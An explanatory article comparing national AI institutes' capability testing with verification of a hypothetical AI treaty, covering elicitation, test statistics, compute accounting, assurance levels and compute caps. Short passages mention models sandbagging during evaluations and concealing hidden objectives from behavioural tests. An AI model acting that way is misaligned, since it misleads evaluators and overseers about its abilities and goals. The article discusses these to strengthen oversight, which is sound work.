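# Dangerous capability evaluation and treaty compliance verification: what AI institutes could and could not carry over

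## What AI institutes test and what a treaty verifier must confirm

A national AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Much of their work is dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon. The company that developed the model usually cooperates, and often gives the institute access to the model before its public release.

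Compliance verification is how one party to an agreement establishes whether another is keeping it. The body that checks is the verifier, and the state whose activities it checks is the declaring state. Inspectors have done this for decades under nuclear and chemical treaties. Nobody does it for AI training, because no treaty limiting AI training is in force. In 2026, however, the UN Secretary-General and people inside the AI companies called for international arrangements that would need such checks. AI institutes are the obvious public bodies to consider for this work because they already test advanced models. How much of their current work a verifier could use depends on the steps each job involves.

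### The institutes and their Network

Ten of these bodies, from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) set four priorities: research on risks and capabilities, common practices for testing, shared approaches to interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. The priorities do not include checking whether a state keeps an agreement. *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarised a workshop where outside experts similarly saw the institutes as evaluators of models, developers of standards and coordinators of outside testers.

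The Network has since moved further towards measurement. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations* announced that, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and the UK became its coordinator. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members, which do not include China, at their meeting in Seoul in July 2026, where they marked the completion of the Network's first guidance document.

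The members also remain national bodies with national purposes. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote in February that CAISI would keep using the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement. That is normal for a government agency, but an inspectorate that served all the parties to a treaty could not describe its job that way.

### One model through an evaluation

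An institute that wants to test whether a developer's unreleased model can break into computer networks starts by making an agreement with the developer. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have arranged for CAISI to evaluate their advanced models, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on US and Chinese AI agencies. These arrangements are voluntary, and CAISI has no power to license a model or hold back its release, so an institute in this position sees only what the developer has agreed to show it.

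Under the Network's guidance, as AISI summarises it, evaluators should define their objective before choosing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set way of marking them. France's institute advises its peers to start earlier, by asking which decision the result will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step. If the decision is whether the developer should add safeguards against hackers, the testers might build practice networks with planted weaknesses and hide a string of text in each that the model can obtain only by breaking in. They must also decide exactly what they are testing. Singapore's institute distinguishes the bare model from the whole system that a customer uses, with its tools and other added layers, and the two can behave quite differently on the same task.

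A first run of the tasks seldom brings out everything the model can do. It may fail because the instructions were unclear, because it had no tool for running code, or because the evaluators cut it off too early. The evaluators then read the failed attempts, change the instructions, add tools, allow more computing time and run the tasks again. This effort to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and under the guidance evaluators repeat it until the result measures what they set out to measure.

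Scoring rules can greatly change the result of an evaluation. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a given practice network on any one attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will expect a success rate of 20%. A tester who allows ten, and counts the network as breached if any of them works, will expect 1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰, or about 89%, if the attempts are independent. Both figures are correct answers to different questions. The Network's guidance on comparing evaluations therefore covers both the settings under which a model produces its answers and the criteria testers use to mark them. It also covers the logs testers should keep so that someone else can trace how they reached a score.

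The last step is to report the results. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as they can about a test's purpose and method, but withhold details such as chemical, biological or cyber test sets and techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. Publishing those details could help an attacker, and could also spoil the test if the questions end up in a later model's training data. Governments can restrict publication further. The Asia Society notes that in June 2026, US officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluation reports while the administration implemented a new executive order on AI.

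The reader of such a report learns what share of the tasks a particular model completed, given the tools it had and the effort the testers put in. The developer may respond by adding safeguards or delaying release.

### One treaty obligation through verification

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, broadly describes verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. The brief lists many claims about AI that a verifier might confirm, including the size of a training run, the number and location of chips, the data that went into a model, the uses of the finished model, and whether its developer carried out promised safety tests. The list also includes the results of capability evaluations, so the work of AI institutes and treaty verifiers overlaps. Most of the other entries concern what people did with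 chips and data, which a test of the model's abilities would not reveal.

The Board regards compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, as one of the most promising things to check. Advanced models need enormous amounts of it. The hardware can be counted, it sits in large data centres that are hard to hide, and one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

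A hypothetical treaty caps any single training run at 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps engineers count to measure compute) and requires each state to declare every run above 10²⁵ FLOP. The figures are invented, but a compute cap is a common example in this debate.

The process begins with a declaration, a state's formal statement of the chips, training runs or deployments that the agreement covers. Our state declares one run, on 20,000 chips, for 60 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and spends about 40% of that capacity on useful work. The compute is the product of these numbers and the seconds in 60 days:

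20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (60 × 86,400) ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is well under the cap. The Board describes a way to catch such runs before they start. Developers would notify their government or an international body, and compute providers would check the notification before running a large job.

The verifier has to establish two things, which nuclear inspectors have long called correctness and completeness. Correctness means that what the state declared is true, in this case that there were 20,000 chips and that the run lasted 60 days. Completeness means that the state declared everything it had to. An undeclared second data centre would make the declaration incomplete, even if every entry in it were accurate. So would an undeclared large run on machines that one of the state's companies rented abroad, if the treaty covers such runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board names renting in other jurisdictions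 as a way around checks that depend on the location of hardware.

To establish either, the verifier needs more evidence than the state's word. The Board sets out four routes: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, mechanisms built into or attached to the hardware, and legal protection for employees who report what they have seen. Experts disagree about how well the hardware route would work between rival states. The most optimistic estimate the Board found was that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic was that it is impossible.

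Suppose the parties have agreed to put a tamper-detecting power meter on the declared data centre, and it records 150 days of the steady, heavy draw that engineers associate with training, where the state declared 60. This mismatch between the declaration and the evidence is an anomaly, but not yet a violation, because it has at least three possible explanations. The state may have trained one model for all 150 days, using about 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in which case the declaration was false and the state broke the cap. It may instead have trained a second model in the other 90 days, using about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would be within the cap but would break the state's duty to declare the run. Or the chips may have spent those 90 days answering users' requests, which this treaty does not regulate, in a pattern that resembled training. The meter readings cannot distinguish between these explanations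 because, as the Board points out, such a device measures energy and cannot attest to the content of the computation.

To resolve the anomaly, the verifier must ask the state for an explanation, then for records that would support it, such as job logs or saved intermediate versions of the model. It may also ask to visit. An honest state has reason to help but may refuse some requests to protect commercial or military secrets, and a dishonest state has reason to give the same excuse.

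Finally, the verifier reports to governments that the explanation holds, that it does not, or that the verifier could not tell. A wrong finding would harm a state in front of its rivals. In nuclear safeguards, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors report through the agency's Director General to a board of member states, which decides whether a state has failed to comply. An AI treaty would need a similar division between the people who establish the facts and the governments that judge and respond.

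### Why verification is under discussion in 2026

International commitments on AI are limited. After the US–China summit of May 2026, the Asia Society counted only one concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The summit, between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing, produced a new government-to-government dialogue on AI, though at first only Beijing announced it as a formal outcome.

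China and the US held the first session in September as part of their existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cites China's commerce ministry. That month Trump and Xi also agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. In November, before another meeting between the presidents in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the plans he described contain no commitment to slow AI development. At that point, then, the dialogue dealt with the kind of work AI institutes do and set no limit on training that a verifier would need to check.

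Employees of the leading AI developers pressed for something stronger on 28 July, when they published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reported 1,324 signatories at the start of August.

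The statement's signatories write that each company and each country faces competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the labs therefore want neutral, government-backed guidance that can confirm a slowdown is happening and hold every company to the same rules. This reasoning connects the statement to verification, although the statement does not use that word or ask anyone to slow down now.

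UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in September that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated and nobody could verify them, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he called on countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. He suggested they could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries need common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported.

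Testing AI models and verifying a pause are different jobs that are easy to confuse. A testing regime could use the AI institutes almost as they are, but verifying a pause requires a body that can find out what a state has been doing in its data centres, including those it has not disclosed.

### Australia's two offices

Few governments have had to consider which of their agencies would verify compliance with an AI treaty. Australia is a useful case because it has one office for AI testing and another for treaty verification.

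The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) handles the country's nuclear and chemical treaty obligations and researches new verification techniques with universities and national laboratories. Australia also hosts 21 facilities of the global system that detects nuclear tests, the third most of any country. The Australian AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in late 2025, is an advisory body with no AI-specific law behind it. Anthropic has committed to joint safety evaluations with the institute under a memorandum with the government. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, an essay of September 2026, points out that the AI institute has no explicit verification mandate and that nothing connects it to ASNO, whose remit covers nuclear and chemical verification. Australia therefore has expertise in both checking on states and testing models, but nobody has the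 job of checking a state's AI training.

The essay advocates for Australia as a verifier, largely because the country has no leading AI companies. A government that hosts such companies might go easy on them, or use inspections to learn their rivals' methods. By the same reasoning, the US and UK institutes would start at a disadvantage, since most of the leading American developers are in California and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The essay concedes that Australia, as a US ally, is unlikely to look neutral to Beijing.

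The Lowy Institute essay recommends a research programme that the two offices would plan together, with universities, start-ups and data-centre operators taking part. It does not go as far as recommending that ASNO take responsibility for AI treaties. An early project could be the power meter from the example above. Preliminary results suggest that patterns of electricity use can help to tell training from other computation, and researchers could test this under working conditions in Australia's 160 data centres.

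## Why measuring a capability differs from proving compliance

An evaluation estimates a property of a model that testers have been given. A verifier has to decide whether a whole state has complied with or violated a treaty, and that state may have models and chips it has not disclosed, so even an excellent test result settles only part of the question.

### What 60 failures establish

Suppose an institute gives a model 60 independent attempts at breaking into a practice network, and every attempt fails. If the model's true success rate is p, the chance of 60 straight failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

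(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.049

A model with a success rate above about 5% would have got in at least once more than 95% of the time, so the testers can put the rate below that. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the upper limit at roughly 3/n after n attempts without a success. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 such attempts, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000.

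The 5% limit applies only to this model, with these instructions and tools, performing as well as it can. With a better tool, the same model might succeed 30% of the time. It might also have been sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, in which case the 60 failures are weak evidence about its ability. The limit is also per attempt, so an attacker with many tries could still get in.

Testers can work on all of these problems by running more trials and trying harder to bring out the model's ability. A second model is a different matter. Say a state has declared the model above, and the verifier thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 0.25 to 1) that the state is also hiding a stronger one. Bayes's rule gives the new odds after the test:

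0.25 × (chance of 60 failures if there is a hidden model ÷ chance of 60 failures if there is none)

The declared model performs the same way in either case, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds do not change. Another 6,000 trials would not change them either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), similarly points out that a verifier with a perfect set of evaluations could still be unaware of hidden models that it ought to test.

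### Dealing with a state instead of a model

Hidden models are a problem even inside one company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of AI developers, use the term "abstraction error" for a finding that is correct for the system examined but wrong for the organisation as a whole. An auditor might correctly conclude that a company's flagship product is safe while a riskier research model runs internally. The company might also change the product's tools or filters a week after the test, so the result no longer applies to what customers use. A state may contain several such companies, as well as military and intelligence laboratories that no outside tester has ever visited.

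The other party's motives also change. A developer that volunteers a model for testing may have reasons to make the result look better, but it usually wants to know if the model is dangerous. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, observed that external evaluations rest almost entirely on trust that developers are not acting as adversaries. Verification researchers assume much less goodwill. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) borrows from cryptography the idea of a "covert adversary", a party that exploits any gap in the checks and complies only where it would probably get caught. If an evaluator's software breaks, the developer's engineers can help fix it, but a verifier has to consider whether such help is part of a deception.

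The verifier also has to establish that a state lacks a capability and that no team is working on one. A demonstration can prove only that a capability exists. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes how verifiers deal with this. They base their work on declarations, which contain a limited number of concrete claims to check, and they look for omissions and inconsistencies. They also rely on the fact that some necessary inputs are finite. The more of a state's computing power a verifier can account for, the less remains for anything forbidden.

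That last method works only if the verifier knows roughly how many chips exist and who has them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch matched only about 15% of the total to specific buildings, but it was looking only for large facilities, so a determined inspectorate could do better. Still, between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

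Finally, errors do more harm in treaty verification than in capability evaluation. If an evaluator underestimates a model, the developer may release it with too few safeguards, while an overestimate wastes some effort or delays a product. Both mistakes can be serious, though further testing can often correct them. A verifier that misses a violation may leave one state honouring a limit while its rival pulls ahead, and one that wrongly reports a violation accuses a government of cheating.

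States tolerate less error in verification when they have more to lose. Harack and colleagues point out that states spent decades solving the verification problem for the Chemical Weapons Convention before they concluded it. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention with no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Governments that regard advanced AI as decisive for their security will presumably want verification at least as strict as the Chemical Weapons Convention's.

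### Accounting for large-scale compute

If a verifier cannot search a country for forbidden models, it can try to show that there was no computing power left over to make one. Baker and colleagues built their scheme on this idea, which they call compute accounting. They limit it to large-scale activity, meaning the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months, and divide the verifier's job into four tasks:

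- check that the state really carried out the training and other computing that it declared;
- check that the declared models, data and code follow the rules;
- check that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work;
- check that there are no undeclared data centres, or scattered collections of chips, large enough for a violation.

Capability evaluations serve the second task and contribute little to the other three. A state that wants to cheat can choose which task to defeat. Suppose, with invented figures, that a verifier has a 95% chance of catching a violation at each of the first three tasks and a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre. A rational cheat would build a hidden data centre, so the verifier's real detection rate would be about 30%. Better evaluations that raised the second task's figure from 95% to 99% would not change that rate.

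The invented treaty from the previous section, which caps any training run at 10²⁶ FLOP and requires states to declare runs above 10²⁵, shows how the accounting would work. Say a state declares 100,000 chips of the same kind as before. Over 90 days, at 40% of their peak speed, they can perform:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The verifier has to account for a little over two thirds of this total to rule out a secret run that breaks the cap, and almost 97% to rule out an undeclared run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Both calculations assume that every chip has been declared. Another 5,000 chips in an undeclared building could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same period without causing any discrepancy in the declared data centres' records. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably detect a data centre once it holds about 10,000 advanced chips, twice as many as in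 this example.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks. The first uses security features inside the chips. For example, a chip with secure boot runs only approved system software, which can record the chip's work for later analysis. This layer would give a verifier the clearest view, but it requires trusting the chips' makers, and states might have to replace older chips.

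Two layers use equipment outside the chips. Network taps copy the data passing between chips so that the verifier can check it against the declared work. Analogue sensors, such as power meters, help the verifier estimate how much work the chips did in total. A secure computer then re-runs samples of the declared work to check that it is genuine and adds up to the expected amount. States could fit some of this equipment to existing data centres.

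The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies, all of which depend on people. They need little new technology and could start soonest. Nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

Several layers are useful because they need not all fail at once. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it only 12.5% of the time. Real layers would share some weaknesses, so the true figure would be higher. Baker and colleagues based their scheme on published research, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, so it is a reasoned design rather than a tested one. They expect states could get around the chip and equipment layers until researchers make substantial progress.

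*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that the state first commit to a complete set of records, in a form it cannot later alter, and that the verifier then choose a random sample to examine. The state therefore cannot alter the records once it learns which ones will be examined, and the verifier does not have to check them all.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) discusses three complementary approaches to verification, which are oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Many of Baker and colleagues' mechanisms would fit these categories. Interviews are a form of oversight, re-running a sample of declared work supplies something close to proof, and taps and sensors are infrastructure. Before choosing among the approaches, Shih and colleagues look at how governments can turn a broad goal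 into a concrete claim that someone can check. "No dangerous models" is not such a claim, but "No training run above 10²⁶ FLOP" comes much closer.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose a single scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that covers both ordinary model testing and treaty verification. An audit's level indicates how much to trust it and what the auditors had to accept without verifying.

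| Level | What the auditors do | What they can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Spend a few weeks on one system, with black-box access and some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
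| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months with partial access to model internals, company records and staff | Negligence; cherry-picked results; differences between policy and practice | Problems in areas they did not sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Monitor the company for years, with white-box access to all its models | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs, if the compute accounting is good enough | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
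| AAL-4, very high | Verify continuously on the assumption that the company is lying, with unannounced inspections and checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs, as far as the equipment allows | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised chip supply chains; unknown flaws in cryptographic tools | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates as loose and very uncertain, and the estimates cover auditing a company. Verifying a state with several developers would cost more, even without a search for hidden data centres.

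AAL-1 was the best practice in use in January 2026. A typical conclusion at that level is that a three-week test found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-4, the "treaty-grade" level, auditors could confirm that a party had kept to a compute cap even if it had tried to evade the checks.

Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible, for three reasons. First, auditors must know that nobody has withheld anything important, but an employee can carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. Second, an auditor's conclusions can quickly go out of date, since a company can switch off a safety feature in seconds. Third, the information that would reassure an auditor is often what the company or state most needs to protect. They thought that with significant investment, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027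 and AAL-4 in late 2027. Harack and colleagues, writing six months earlier, judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could do so after five years of serious effort.

Research during 2026 has improved the prospects for checking declared work. One old difficulty was that a cheat could blame a mismatch on numerical noise, because AI chips can give slightly different answers when they repeat a calculation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* describes a way to reproduce a model's outputs exactly, so the check either passes or fails. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking a cluster's declared work against the data that flows in and out of it. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (November 2026) reported that a sensor on a chip's power supply caught all 188 episodes of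 forbidden training that the experimenter hid among permitted work.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that a clever cheat could hide computation equal to at least 41% of a machine's declared capacity from a verifier who had only power measurements. Tight restrictions, including letting the verifier re-run the declared work, cut the figure to 5.9%. In the invented treaty, the 5.9% limit would be enough to rule out a breach of the cap but not an undeclared run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

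None of these methods finds a data centre that the state has not declared. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection of undeclared sites to be the first part of verification to become unworkable as developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer chips, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings. Shih and colleagues say that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research and testing. Treaty-grade assurance is therefore still not achievable in December 2026, although assurance about declared computing looks considerably closer than it did in January.

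### Certifying a test result to a rival

Evaluation becomes part of verification when one state has to convince another that a test result is genuine. For instance, a treaty might allow a model's release only after the model had failed a set of tests on cyberattacks. Developers' own reports would not be enough. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that existing self-reporting rules do not replace external verification, and Scher and Thiergart think self-reported results provide very little confidence by themselves.

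Scher and Thiergart set three conditions for a convincing result. The testers must have examined the right model, both sides must have kept their secrets, and the test must measure what it is supposed to. AI institutes already work on the third condition. The other two arise because the result must convince a rival, and a good test does not satisfy them.

The leading technical solution is a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of a chip that runs only approved code and hides its contents even from the computer's owner. First, both states inspect the program that will run the test. The declaring state then loads its model and the verifier loads its questions, both encrypted. The program runs the test and releases very little information, perhaps only "pass" or "fail", so that neither side can use the result to extract the other's secrets.

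The chip also computes a hash, a short string that works as a fingerprint of the model and its code, and signs it with a secret key. Later the verifier requests a hash from the chips that serve the public. If the two hashes differ, the state tested one model and released another.

An article in Lawfare presents this family of techniques as a remarkable solution that would let a verifier be certain the right code ran on the right data without seeing the data. Existing chips do not yet justify that certainty, though the mathematics may. Scher and Thiergart considered the problem nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but warned that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. The declaring state usually physically possesses the hardware, and Nvidia had not designed its version to resist advanced physical attacks. If the chips had flaws that nobody could repair,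 they wrote, even these simple guarantees could take several years to achieve.

According to Brundage and colleagues, AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have run a confidential evaluation on Nvidia chips, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. *Beyond Training*, a survey published in September 2026, rates the underlying technology as ready for production and its use in AI services as a near-term prospect. It also found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented a service that uses it.

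Elicitation takes repeated attempts and adjustments, and evaluators may also want to retrain the model slightly or look at its internal activity. They can do none of this in the sealed environment, where a fixed program returns one word. The states could approve a more flexible program, but it would be harder to inspect and would give each side more chances to extract secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that human inspectors in a data centre that both sides trust may sometimes be the better choice. They also raise the possibility of a jointly built AI system running the tests, but both states would have to trust that system.

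Better security also cannot fix a weak test. MIRI published Scher and Thiergart's work and, in March 2026, a digest of it titled *Summary*. *Summary* says that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Scher and Thiergart would like states to prove that they have brought out a model's full capability, but concede that this may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

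Even a flawless certificate covers only one model. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies could check whether a state is using a much stronger one by looking for the economic or military effects of powerful AI. They admit that two of the most important uses, cyber operations and AI research itself, would be hard to spot.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

One could object that proving compliance is a stricter version of what AI institutes already do. The four assurance levels form a continuous scale, and verifiers do not achieve certainty either. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers might settle for 90% confidence. Institutes also worry about models that underperform on purpose, so they already have some experience of being deceived.

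The objection is right about much of verification. If a verifier draws 60 declared training records at random and finds them all genuine, the rule of three applies as it did to the 60 failed break-ins, so the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the declared records are false. Checking more records gives a tighter limit, and an institute's statisticians could already do this work.

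The argument fails for undeclared activity. Random sampling requires a complete list, and the verifier has no list of hidden data centres. Taking more samples from the declared list does not change the odds that a hidden data centre exists, just as running more trials on the declared model did not. The assurance levels reflect this. Auditors who move from AAL-1 to AAL-4 do more testing, but most of what they add is compute accounting, surprise inspections, hardware checks and rewards for whistleblowers.

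A similar limit applies to testing a single model. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability, but deny that they can show it has no hidden objectives, because a model that conceals an objective throughout the test produces the same results as one that never had it. They propose examining the model's internal activity, and cite an experiment in which simple detectors trained on that activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Institutes with that kind of access could partly overcome this limit for the models they are shown.

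How much proving compliance differs from measuring a capability depends on what the treaty requires. A rule that one named model must pass a test before release would give the verifier a task close to certified evaluation, but a cap on every training run in a country would require accounting for all the compute in that country.

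## Treaty limits on capability compared with limits on compute

A treaty on advanced AI could restrict what models can do, how much computing goes into making them, or some combination of the two.

A capability limit forbids models that can do specified things. A treaty might ban building any model that completes more than half of an agreed set of cyberattack tasks. The verifier has to test models, as AI institutes already do, and also find every model that needs testing.

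A compute cap limits the number of operations allowed in one training run, or the computing power one party may hold, regardless of what the resulting model can do. The verifier counts chips and hours and does not need to test models.

A hybrid treaty uses compute as a trigger. A developer whose training run will cross a compute threshold must submit the model for evaluation, and whether work may continue depends on the result. The verifier needs compute accounting to identify which runs crossed the threshold, and evaluators to assess what the resulting models can do.

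Governments have already written compute thresholds into domestic rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that these rules rely on developers' own figures. The EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical way to check those figures, though a rival state would want one under a treaty.

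### The compute in one training run

Engineers estimate the compute for a training run with a standard approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words it trains on. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for them N counts only the parameters used.

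A model with 200 billion active parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, needs:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations a second in a common number format. Training uses perhaps 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. One chip therefore gets through about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, and the whole run takes:

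(1.2 × 10²⁵) ÷ (3.456 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 347,000 chip-days

That is 5,000 chips for 69 days. Under the invented treaty from the earlier sections, the state would have to declare this run but would be well within the cap.

A project of this size is hard to carry out without leaving evidence, because somebody has to sell the chips, connect the power, install the cooling and employ the staff. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips alone would cost around $156 million. They would draw roughly 5 megawatts, using more than 8 gigawatt-hours of electricity over the 69 days, and nearly all of that energy would leave the building as heat.

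None of this guarantees discovery. A 5-megawatt site is too small for satellites to detect reliably. A patient state could also use 1,000 chips for 347 days. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the rooftop cooling equipment at a site that size looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. But inspectors, customs officers and intelligence agencies still have something to look for.

A capability has no physical signature comparable to that of compute. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the option to restrain AI, puts the size of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. The building and its electricity bill don't show whether the model can break into a network. Two training runs of the same size can produce models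 with different abilities because their developers used different data and methods. A verifier therefore has to run a model to learn what it can do, which requires knowing that the model exists.

The main practical argument for compute caps is that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) chose compute for this reason in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), although they write that they would rather limit capabilities. They cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as an example of a numerical limit that leaves less room for argument than a verbal one.

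Proposed compute limits vary widely. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four proposals that would ban training outright above a certain level. One put the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The example run would use twelve times the first limit and slightly exceed the second. The other two proposals would allow it with a licence.

### How a compute cap can fail

The strongest objection to a cap is that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling as researchers find better training methods and data. Barnett reports estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The table shows, for both ends of this range, how many chips could train a model as capable as the one in the example run in the same 69 days.

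| Annual fall in compute needed | Now | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 5,000 chips | 1,667 | 556 | 185 |
| 60-fold | 5,000 chips | 83 | 1 or 2 | less than 1 |

Scher and colleagues' draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At the slow rate, the example run would fit into such a cluster after a little over five years, and at the fast rate after about 17 months. A treaty's drafters could not know in advance which rate would hold. Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

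Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has also been falling, by about 13-fold a year. This is largely the cost of running models, which also depends on chip prices and competition between suppliers, so it cannot replace an estimate of training compute. The rate of decline also depends heavily on the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only about threefold on another.

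As a result, advanced abilities spread quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less on several measures. A cap that keeps a dangerous capability out of large data centres may therefore work only briefly unless something also slows the research.

Distributed training hides a run that is over the cap by spreading it across many sites, whereas better algorithms can bring a dangerous model under the cap, where it is legal. The 5,000 chips in the example would fill 313 clusters of 16, each drawing about as much power as a few homes at peak demand. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, clusters that work on the same job count as a single cluster however far apart they are, so the state would be breaking the rules, but the verifier would have difficulty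 detecting it.

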